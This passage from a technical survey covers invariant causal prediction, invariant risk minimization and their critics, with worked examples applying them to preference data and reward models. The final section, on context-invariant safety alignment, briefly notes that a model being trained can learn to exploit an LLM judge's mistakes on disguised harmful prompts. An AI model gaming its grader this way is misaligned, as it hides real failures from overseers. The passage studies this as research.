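**A meaningful order.** Suppose two language models wrote the responses, and the newer model's response always comes first. One response in each pair is correct, and people choose it 75% of the time. If the newer model is correct in 70% of pairs on one forum and 50% on another, people choose its response in 60% and 50% of pairs, respectively. The empty set now fails because these rates differ, while correctness still passes, so ICP can identify correctness as a cause if every subset without it fails.

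The guarantee still holds if the order of the responses depends only on things settled before the choice, and if the newer model's responses have no unmeasured appeal that differs between forums. In the numerical example, the choice determines where the phrase goes, so putting the response with the phrase first would break the first condition. No order that meets that condition would help with sources A and B, because they are identical in everything that precedes the choice.

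**Pointwise ratings.** Annotators could instead approve or reject each response separately. Suppose they approve 75% of correct responses and 25% of wrong ones. If half the responses are correct on one forum and 70% on another, the approval rates are 50% and 60%, so the empty set fails the invariance test. The formal guarantee is unchanged, but its premise is harder to meet. If one forum's annotators are stricter, correct responses get different approval rates on the two forums, and correctness fails the test too. Pairwise comparisons would cancel a general difference in strictness.

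Asking annotators *how much* better one response is would keep the comparison and still give ICP a difference between forums to use. The average answer is zero when the responses are shown in random order, but answers would vary more on a forum where the two responses usually differ in quality. This requires annotators on all the forums to use the scale in the same way.

**The most predictive invariant set.** Instead of intersecting the passing subsets, a developer could take the one that predicts choices best. In sources A and B, that subset is correctness. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) states that such a rule works for linear models when adding any spurious cue that helps prediction makes the fitted weights differ between environments.

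Without that condition, the rule can select the wrong features. If the phrase were on 90% of chosen responses in both sources, all four subsets would pass. ICP would still return no features, but the rule would select the most predictive subset, correctness and the phrase together, which is right in 10% of target pairs.

The rule can also leave a cause and an effect tied. Gu and colleagues describe a label with one cause and one effect, where the effect depends on the label four times as strongly in the second environment as in the first. Each feature has the same fitted weight in both environments when used alone, but not when the two are used together. Each feature also has an average squared error of 0.5 across the two environments. Comparing the spread of the errors, as Peters and colleagues do, would distinguish the effect from the cause, because the effect's error is 0.8 in one environment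 and 0.2 in the other. Gu and colleagues note that such ties are rare when the environments come from interventions on the features.

**Weaker error control.** ICP guarantees that, with high probability, it names no false causes. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (Li and Goeman, 2026) offers two looser guarantees. One limits the expected share of false causes among the named features. The other gives a lower bound on the number of true causes in any group of features the user picks. In one set of simulations, eight of ten features were true causes. ICP named 1.37 on average at the 5% level, while the lower bound on the number of true causes among all ten averaged 3.24.

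Neither guarantee helps with randomized pairs. The lower bound for a group is the smallest number of its members in any passing subset. The empty set passes and contains none of them, so the bound is zero for every group. Naming any features under the other guarantee requires strong enough evidence against the hypothesis that no feature is a cause. Li and Goeman's method can provide that evidence only if the p-value for this hypothesis, which is the empty set's own p-value, is at most $\alpha$.

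Li and Goeman also change what happens when every subset fails. They output every feature, whereas Peters and colleagues output nothing. Both conventions satisfy the guarantee when the premise holds. But when every subset fails because annotators differ between forums, outputting nothing is much safer.

### Do preferences meet the premises?

#### Annotators who differ by domain

Technical language fails the test on the earlier pair of forums, which have different shares of experts, so ICP will miss this cause. However, ICP should not select a false cause in its place.

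Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test for cases where the label's mechanism changes in a few environments. It keeps a subset of features if their relation to the label is the same in all but at most $V$ environments. This could work with ten forums, one of which is full of experts, but with two forums and $V=1$, every subset passes.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the relation between features and label to change in every environment. They split it into a part that stays fixed and a part that a developer can estimate from unlabelled target data:

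$$P^e(Y=y\mid x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi^e(x)\big).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same everywhere, and $\psi^e$ varies with the environment but does not involve the label. In their main example, $\psi^e$ comes from a feature $Z$ that the label affects in the same way in all environments. For a label with two values,

$$\mathbb E^e[Z\mid x]=g_1(x)\,P^e(Y=1\mid x)+g_2(x)\,P^e(Y=2\mid x).$$

Labelled sources give $g_1$ and $g_2$, the averages of $Z$ for each label, and unlabelled target data give the left-hand side. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ differ, the developer can solve for the label's probability in the target.

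For preferences, $Z$ could be something people do after reading, such as copying text. Suppose users copy from the more technical answer 80% of the time when they prefer it and 30% of the time when they don't. On a new forum with no recorded choices, they copy from it 45% of the time. If $p$ is the share of users there who prefer the more technical answer, then $0.8p+0.3(1-p)=0.45$, so $p=0.3$. The method therefore recovers a preference that differs from those in the sources, which neither ICP nor marginal matching can do.

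A suitable $Z$ is hard to find because features of the text are usually not effects of the choice. The opening phrase is an effect of the choice, but its relation to the choice differs between sources. Goddard and Xiang tested their method on simulations and on an optical device in a laboratory, where it beat the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with, but they did not test it on text.

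#### Hidden causes

Developers rarely measure everything that affects a choice. In the earlier example, the stronger language model is more often correct and uses more bullet points, so the response with bullet points wins 60% of pairs even though people judge only correctness. If the same two models supply the responses on both forums, that figure is the same on each, and bullet points pass the invariance test. A developer who has not measured correctness and picks the most predictive invariant set would conclude that people like bullet points.

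ICP's intersection rule is more robust. Peters and colleagues show that if an omitted variable makes the true set of causes fail the invariance test, ICP usually returns no features. Under some further assumptions, any features it does return still affect the label, at least indirectly. They also adapt the test to linear models with hidden causes, if the distribution of those causes is the same in every environment. The guarantee still holds, but ordinary regression can no longer find the weights, and a brute-force search takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

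#### Text without a list of features

ICP needs a table of variables, but a response is text. A language model can rate responses on named features, as in the earlier studies of what drives human choices, but its ratings are noisy. Suppose people choose the correct response 75% of the time on each of two forums. An automated checker identifies the correct response in 90% of pairs on the first forum and 70% on the second, where the questions are harder. People then choose the response the checker marked as correct in 70% of pairs on the first forum ($0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25$) and 60% on the second. Measured correctness therefore fails ICP's test, even though people favor correct responses equally on both forums. Invariant risk minimization aims to learn the features from the text instead of starting from a list.

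### The cost of searching

ICP tests every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The 23 features that Sharma and colleagues used to study sycophancy would give about 8.4 million subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest first using ordinary regression to select a few promising features, or limiting the size of the subsets. The search can also stop as soon as the empty set passes. This happens with randomized pairs, so ICP finishes very quickly on them but doesn't identify any causal features.

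Gu and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can avoid the problem in general. They consider linear models with two environments and assume that the developer knows all the averages and correlations exactly. Even then, deciding whether any subset of features predicts the label with the same nonzero weights in both environments is NP-hard, so under that assumption no algorithm can do it for every dataset in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The result holds even when the data determine the right answer uniquely.

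This applies to the worst case. Gu and colleagues also propose an efficient method that works under additional conditions. It adds a penalty to ordinary regression that is larger for features that can make predictions vary more between environments when included. A weak penalty gives nearly the ordinary regression model, while a strong one gives the causal model when the conditions hold. Intermediate penalties keep some of the predictive power of unstable features.

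Their example of why a developer might want this is a classifier that tells cows from camels. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of photos in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background because the match rate varies between environments. That is the right decision if the rate falls to 0% in the target environment, but it discards useful information if the rate stays above 50%.

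### Do causal predictors transfer better?

The largest test, from 2024, went badly for causal features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. They used published research to sort each task's features into those that almost certainly cause the outcome, a larger group that arguably do, and the rest. They then trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

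In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy both in the training domains and in new ones, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the models limited to clearly causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome. Adding features that the outcome causes, such as the complications of diabetes, improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. ICP returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

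Their clearly causal group was sometimes tiny, with only 5 of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital. But the larger group also failed to beat the full set, as did nearly all of 500 random selections per task. The few exceptions came from a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where removing the skill being tested improved transfer, although that skill surely affects the answer. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, without disputing the theory itself.

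Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features were poor examples of stable causes. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, many features labelled causal had the least stable relation to the outcome, while the relation hardly changed for many of the other features. Machlanski and colleagues attribute this to mislabelled features or unmeasured causes. This explains the result well, but developers could face the same problems, because they would have to identify causes with similar expert knowledge and similarly incomplete data.

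They also simulated a case where a model using only the causal feature does better than one using every feature. The outcome is $y=ax+s\,b\cdot r+\text{noise}$, where $s$ changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test. They call $x$ causal and $r$ non-causal, but $r$ helps determine $y$ in this equation, so it is also a cause, and its effect reverses in the test. The simulation therefore shows the value of using stable features rather than causal ones.

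In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the advantage of using all features over only causal ones to hidden causes whose distribution changes between domains. They prove that in such cases a good predictor cannot rely on invariant relationships alone and must learn ones specific to each environment. Extra features help by acting as proxies for the hidden causes. In their experiment based on Nastl and Hardt's groups of features, a standard tree-based model reached 69.9% accuracy in new domains with the causal features and 77.0% with all features. The drop in accuracy from the training domains was also smaller with all features, at 8 points compared with 11. In a preference dataset, the style of a question could act as a proxy for whether an expert wrote it.

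The size of the shift also matters, because after a small shift a spurious cue may still predict more accurately than the causes do. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) argues that a benchmark can test causal methods only if its spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. Preference data can meet this condition. For example, length predicts opposite choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data and in RAIL, although this reversal could reflect what people want from each kind of answer.

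Some favourable evidence comes from language models, though it concerns a different kind of cause. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested which features inside a model best predict whether its answer is correct, and found that the features the model uses to produce the answer were the most reliable predictors when the inputs changed. An experimenter can intervene on a model's internal features directly, which is much harder to do with an annotator's reasons.

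A few target labels can make causal knowledge more useful. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear regression with plenty of source data, a small labelled target sample and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. The developer trains one predictor per set on the source and uses the target labels to choose among them. If the best predictor's target error is lower than every other's by at least $\Delta$, the number of labels needed is roughly

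$$n\approx\frac{\log(\text{number of candidate sets})}{\Delta},$$

up to a constant, provided that the source is large enough and its features are not too different from the target's. With far fewer labels, no algorithm can reliably match the best candidate. Large shifts tend to make $\Delta$ large, so causal knowledge helps most when the domains differ most.

This suggests that ICP can be useful even when its final answer is empty, because the subsets that pass can serve as the list of candidates. For sources A and B, the candidates are correctness and the empty set, which score 75% and 50% in the target. A few dozen labelled target pairs would usually be enough to choose correctness.

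## Invariant risk minimization and its critics

Invariant causal prediction tests features that the developer has already listed and measured. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), instead trains a network to compute a representation whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

### The two-level objective

Write $\Phi$ for the part of the network that turns an input into a representation, $w$ for the predictor on top of it, and $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$. IRM solves

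$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint is a second optimization problem inside the first. It requires finding the best predictor on a representation separately in each environment. The representation satisfies the constraint if one predictor is best in all of them. IRM chooses the representation with the lowest total loss among those that satisfy the constraint.

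With squared error or logistic loss, the best predictor gives the average label for each value of the representation. So a representation passes if, for any two environments $e$ and $e'$,

$$\mathbb E^e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]=\mathbb E^{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$$

at every value $h$ that occurs in both. For yes-or-no labels this is the same condition that ICP tests, applied to learned features.

Correctness is invariant across sources A and B, and so is a representation that records nothing. ICP intersects the two and returns no features. IRM keeps correctness because its loss is lower (0.56 versus 0.69), so the random order of the responses isn't an obstacle for IRM. But IRM, like the rule of choosing the most predictive invariant subset, lacks ICP's guarantee against identifying false causes.

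### From the objective to a penalty

Solving the problem exactly would require refitting a predictor in every environment at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that ordinary training software can handle.

1. Add a term to the loss, with weight $\lambda$, that measures how far $w$ is from the best predictor in each environment.
2. The obvious measure is the distance between $w$ and the best weights, but it misbehaves near the solution. Suppose a reward model records the opening phrase as $c$ when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The best weight on that component is $2.20/c$ in source A and $1.39/c$ in source B. At $c=0.01$ the two weights are 220 and 139, and they move further apart as $c$ shrinks. At $c=0$ the phrase is gone and so is the disagreement. The penalty is therefore largest right next to the answer.
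3. Use the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ instead. For a convex loss it is zero exactly when $w$ is best, and it shrinks smoothly as $c$ goes to 0.
4. Fix $w$. Otherwise the network could divide the representation by 100 and multiply $w$ by 100, which changes no prediction but makes the gradient 100 times smaller. Fixing $w$ costs nothing, because the network can adjust the representation to suit any nonzero $w$.
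5. For linear predictors, a single number is enough. The representation can be the prediction itself, and $w$ can be the constant 1.

The result is IRMv1, the version that people actually run:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

In a reward model, $w$ multiplies every score. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the derivative in environment $e$ is $-\mathbb E^e[\Delta\,\sigma(-\Delta)]$. The model is underconfident in that environment if this slope is negative, because scaling up the scores would lower the loss there, and overconfident if it is positive. The next table gives the slopes for four reward models on sources A and B.

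| Reward model | Weights (correctness, phrase) | Average loss | Slope in A | Slope in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both | 1.10, 1.73 | 0.35 | −0.058 | +0.058 |
| Phrase alone | 0, 1.73 | 0.42 | −0.087 | +0.087 |
| Correctness alone | 1.10, 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Same score for every response | 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is higher for models that use the phrase, but only slightly. The squared slopes of the ordinary model add up to 0.0067, while dropping the phrase raises the total loss over the two sources by 0.42. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, therefore has to exceed about 62 before a model that uses correctness alone beats the ordinary one. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the loss.

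With 200 pairs per source, the standard error of the ordinary model's slope would be about 0.033 in source A and 0.045 in source B, each more than half the slope. Noise also makes the squared slope positive even when the true slope is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying slopes from two separate batches, but the resulting estimate is still noisy.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses the same percentages as the running example. Arjovsky and colleagues labeled MNIST images of handwritten digits 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, then colored each image red or green so that the color matched the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The digit corresponds to correctness and the color to the opening phrase.

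| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 achieved most of the accuracy of a network without access to color. This is impressive because its two training environments differed by only 10 percentage points, and it needed no target images or list of features.

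It did need target labels, though. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tuned the method by training networks with random settings and keeping the one whose lowest accuracy across all three environments, *including the test environment*, was highest. They chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

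### Penalizing differences in loss

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses:

$$\min\ \sum_e R^e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R^1,\dots,R^m).$$

The ordinary model has a loss of 0.29 in source A and 0.42 in source B, while a model that uses only correctness has a loss of 0.56 in both. With a large $\beta$, V-REx therefore favors the model that ignores the phrase, despite its higher loss. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment, again with settings tuned on that environment.

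The two penalties fail in different cases. In the discussion of conditional matching, every pair on one forum has exactly one correct response, and half the pairs on the other have two. A reward model that scores only correctness has a loss of 0.56 on the first forum and 0.63 on the second, because nobody can predict the choice between two correct responses. V-REx penalizes this difference even though people judge by the same standard on both forums, while IRMv1 adds no penalty because its slope is zero on both.

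V-REx did better than IRM when the training environments also differed in how common each digit or color was. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a search over 340 settings for three such versions of Colored MNIST. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in 2% to 24% of trials. That is still too rare for a developer to use the method without already knowing which settings work.

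### What a zero penalty misses

IRMv1's penalty tests only whether rescaling all the predictions together would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues show that a model can pass this test while relying on a cue more than an ordinarily trained model does.

Their example is Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The label is +1 or −1. The digit agrees with it 90% of the time in every environment. The color agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The invariant prediction is 0.8 in the digit's direction, whatever the color. But with squared loss and an unlimited $\lambda$, IRMv1 prefers the predictor in the second column here:

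| Digit and color | Prediction, in the digit's direction | True average, environment 1 | True average, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Disagree | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The predictor is overconfident when the two bits agree and underconfident when they disagree. Weighted by how often each case occurs and how large the prediction is, the two errors cancel in both environments, so the slope is zero. This predictor fails the full IRM condition because the true average at each prediction differs between environments.

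| Loss | Ordinary training | Full IRM | IRMv1, unlimited $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training environment 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Color agrees with the label 10% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 still picks the false solution after adding any number of environments in which the color disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time, because that solution has a slope of zero in all of them. V-REx would detect the problem here, because the losses of 0.15 and 0.17 differ.

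For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same equations in the two-feature example have a false solution only if the stable feature predicts more than about 92% of choices. At 75% there is none, so strict IRMv1 recovers correctness from sources A and B.

Suppose that people choose the correct response 95% of the time and that the phrase is still on 90% and 80% of chosen responses. Kamath and colleagues report a failure with logistic loss at these percentages. Ordinary training gives the phrase a weight of 1.73, and strict IRMv1 gives it 2.04. Both models rank the correct response first in every pair, so they have the same accuracy despite the difference. But a language model trained against the IRMv1 scores would gain more from each use of the phrase. Human choices are seldom this predictable, though they may be in some safety data, since one of Le and colleagues' reward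 models was 96% accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Kamath and colleagues also criticize IRMv1's sensitivity to sampling error. They took three environments from which IRM learns the right predictor and changed the percentages slightly, as a finite sample would. For instance, the digit disagreed with the label in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of cases instead of 25% in all three. The strict version of IRMv1 then returned the predictor that always answers 0. A symmetrical two-bit predictor has only two free numbers, and the slightly inconsistent equations from the three environments generally have no common solution except zero. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids the collapse, but the right value depends on the sample size, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

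Even the full version of IRM can select a poor predictor when several satisfy its invariance condition. In another of their examples, two features are each invariant on their own but not together. The first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second gives a loss between about 0.455 and 0.5, depending on the environment. If the training environments all fall at the low end of that range, IRM picks the second feature, which does worse than the first elsewhere.

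More encouragingly, they also prove that almost any two environments are enough to identify every representation that the full IRM condition allows, provided that the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments come from a family that varies smoothly enough (technically, it must be analytic). Sources A and B belong to such a family, in which only the phrase's percentage varies.

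### More cues than environments

Text has more than one cue. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many environments IRM needs when many features are unstable. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and two groups of features depend on it:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I).$$

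The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the mean and variance of the environmental features $z_e$ change with the environment. The network's input is a function of both groups that loses no information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data to separate the objective's faults from the effects of small samples.

Let $d_e$ be the number of environmental features and $E$ the number of training environments. Suppose the network's input is a linear function of the features and the representation is also linear. Apart from degenerate cases, two results follow. If $E>d_e$, IRM finds the best invariant predictor. If $E\le d_e$, some representation that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so the IRM objective favors it over that predictor.

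A small example shows how a wrong representation can look invariant. Suppose that good responses average +1 on one cue and +0.5 on another in forum 1, and +0.5 and +1 in forum 2. Bad responses average the negatives, and each cue has a standard deviation of 1. Each cue's average changes between forums, but their sum averages 1.5 for good responses on both, with the same spread, so it looks perfectly stable. A predictor based on the sum is 86% accurate on both forums, while one based on a truly stable feature that averages 0.67 for good responses would be 75% accurate. In a target domain where both cues reverse, the predictor based on the sum is 14% accurate.

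Adding a third forum with averages of 1 and 0 would reveal that the sum is unstable, and no other combination of the two cues works equally well on all three forums. In general, hiding the instability requires $d_e$ weights that satisfy $E$ equations, and such weights usually exist when $d_e \geq E$. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that enough varied environments are *sufficient* in a linear model. Rosenfeld and colleagues established a lower threshold for classification and proved that IRM fails below it.

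As in this example, a predictor that uses *only* environmental features can beat the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that it does so in every environment where some apparently stable combination of these features is more informative than all the invariant features together. They expect this to be common when there are far more environmental features than environments.

Preference data seem to fall short of this standard. Le and colleagues compared six preference datasets. Earlier sections described five features whose relation to people's choices differs between datasets: length, jokes, informality, politeness and agreement with the user. If each dataset counts as an environment, six are just enough for five such features, but using one as the target leaves one too few. The number of such features may also be higher than five, since Sharma and colleagues measured 23 features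 and DIAL's representation has 2,048 components.

This comparison is rough. Features whose effects rise and fall together across domains count as one, so the relevant number may be well below 23. A developer can also get more environments by dividing a dataset by forum, month or type of task. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that a random split produces environments that are all alike, and that a split on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance. For example, splitting pairs by whether the chosen response was correct would make correctness look unstable.

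Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In one class of linear models, the sample size needed from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ of the $d$ dimensions are invariant, $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments, and $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features' behavior varies between them. In sources A and B, the correlation between the phrase and the choice is 0.8 and 0.6, a difference of 0.2. If source B had the phrase on half of its chosen responses, the difference would be 0.8. By this formula, four times the diversity would cut the required sample by a factor of 16.

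Even with diverse environments, the result still requires more environments than spurious dimensions. It assumes that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, and $E$ environments can cover at most $E-1$ independent directions.

Zhou and colleagues also show that finding the invariant features can require too much computation even when the data identify them. They construct cases with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm would. The result applies to the worst case and depends on an unproved assumption about a related search problem.

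### Networks that behave well only near the training data

In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to succeed with enough environments. For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy IRMv1 almost perfectly and still fail.

The construction places a large ball around each training environment's average environmental features, so that the balls contain nearly all the training data. The representation keeps only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. With 100 environmental features and balls of a suitable size, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside. The penalty is tiny, and the few examples outside the balls have a lower average loss than they would under the invariant predictor.

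In a new environment far enough from the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the model predicts as an ordinarily trained model would. If the environmental features have also reversed strongly enough, it gets more than 97% of examples wrong. The same construction works against V-REx and several similar methods.

This proves that such a model exists, but not that training finds it. Kamath and colleagues note that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Preference domains may well overlap just as little, since a network can easily recognize a language or a forum from the text. It could then behave one way on the forums it was trained on and another way everywhere else.

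### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, also ran the test that did most to damage its reputation. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common set of experiments for methods that train on several labelled domains and predict in a new one. The first version compared nine methods on seven image datasets. For each method and each held-out domain, they trained networks with 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

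They paid unusual attention to how a developer picks the final model from those 20, and compared three rules:

- Choose the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the settings that do best on the domain left out.
- Choose the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target, which a developer in this position would not have.

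The table gives the average target accuracy over the seven datasets. The matching methods match the training domains to each other because DomainBed provides no target data for training.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving a domain out | Chosen on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Matching with MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
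| Matching means and covariances (CORAL) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial matching | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Adversarial matching within each class | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two. They suspect that larger networks, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain its success, and they say that other methods might benefit from these too. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

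IRM's small lead with target labels comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, IRM's average in the last column is 1.8 points below that of ordinary training.

The study's most informative results are on Colored MNIST. IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using target labels, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they used the training domains instead. Each score averages three tests, with a different environment held out in each. When the reversed environment is used for training, its correlation between color and label roughly cancels the other training environment's, so ordinary training relies on the digit. With the original percentages, a perfect version of ordinary training would score 75%, 75% and 10%, an average of 53%.

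So some of the IRM networks had learned to use the digit, but they could not be identified without target labels. Choosing networks by their accuracy on the training domains favors those that use color, because color predicts the label correctly in 85% of training images and the digit in only 75%. Holding out one domain for validation doesn't fix this for sources A and B either, since a reward model trained on A and tested on B scores 80% if it follows the phrase and 75% if it follows correctness.

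Later results have not improved the case for IRM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* found that V-REx did about as well as IRM and ordinary training on four of the DomainBed datasets. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 81.4% for MMD matching on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Several newer methods do better than ordinary training there, and the best reaches 87.3%.

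On text, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven remedies for the accuracy that malicious-prompt classifiers lose on new datasets. The remedies included adversarial adaptation but not IRM. The best one gained 0.7 points, while the accuracy gap for one of the models was 8.4 points.

### Replies to the critics

The theoretical objections led to new constraints. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) combines IRM with a limit on how much information the representation keeps. When the stable features already determine the label, a spurious cue doesn't improve the predictions, but neither ordinary training nor IRM penalizes it, so it can stay in the model and cause errors when the data change. The information bottleneck adds a penalty for keeping such cues.

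Preferences are usually not like this. In the running example, people choose the correct response only 75% of the time, so the phrase improves the predictions, and a bottleneck has to outweigh that improvement. A bottleneck would also do little about the sum of two cues on the two forums, because the sum is a single number, like the stable feature, and predicts better.

The reply to DomainBed is stronger. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that Salaudeen's 2024 paper called for, in which a spurious cue reverses or becomes much weaker. They look for "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new one. If a cue had reversed, the models that relied on it most would do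 best in training and worst in the test. In the running example, a model trained in the ordinary way on source A scores 90% there and 10% in the target, while a model that uses only correctness scores 75% in both, so the line slopes downwards. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a cue, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the pattern.

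Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark built around spurious cues, makes the same observation. If the relation between inputs and labels is fixed, the raw input already satisfies the IRM condition, and IRM offers no advantage. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training to do well whenever people label inputs almost deterministically and in the same way everywhere, as they mostly do with photos of dogs. Preference labels differ because they are noisy and depend on who is choosing.

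Averages can also hide failures within a benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets and found groups of examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold. Such a search will turn up some examples by chance, but the groups they found are semantically coherent, which suggests that the models share a real weakness.

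This reply explains why IRM gained nothing on six of the seven datasets, but not why its advantage on the seventh, where the cue does reverse, appeared only with target labels. Results on medical data are similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and flipped them in the test environment. Methods designed to generalize to new domains clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was so extreme that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they did far worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

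Any better benchmark would also have limits, because the value of dropping an unstable feature depends on the target domain, as with the cows and camels. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates pairs of shifts that produce exactly the same distribution of observed inputs. A model does better with an extra feature under one shift in each pair, but better without it under the other if that shift is large. A method that uses unlabelled inputs to decide whether to keep the feature makes the same choices under both shifts, so its error falls between those of always keeping the feature and always dropping it.

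## Invariance penalties and edited responses in preference training

Unlabelled inputs can't show whether an unstable feature will help in the target, so a method that aims to keep the right features needs other information. Work on preference training gets this information mainly from prompts whose answers a program can check and from responses with edits whose effect on quality someone claims to know.

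### Closing a gap from the wrong side

V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the training of a language model rather than a reward model. The environments are *contexts*, which are different ways to present the same underlying request. Some contexts restrict the answer, as a multiple-choice question does, so a simple program can grade it. Others are open-ended, including prompts that disguise a harmful request, and usually require another language model to judge the answer. The model being trained can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

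Write $R_a$ for the average loss in the checkable context, which they call the anchor, and $R_o$ for the average loss in the open one. (The loss here is the reward with its sign reversed.) With two contexts, V-REx minimizes

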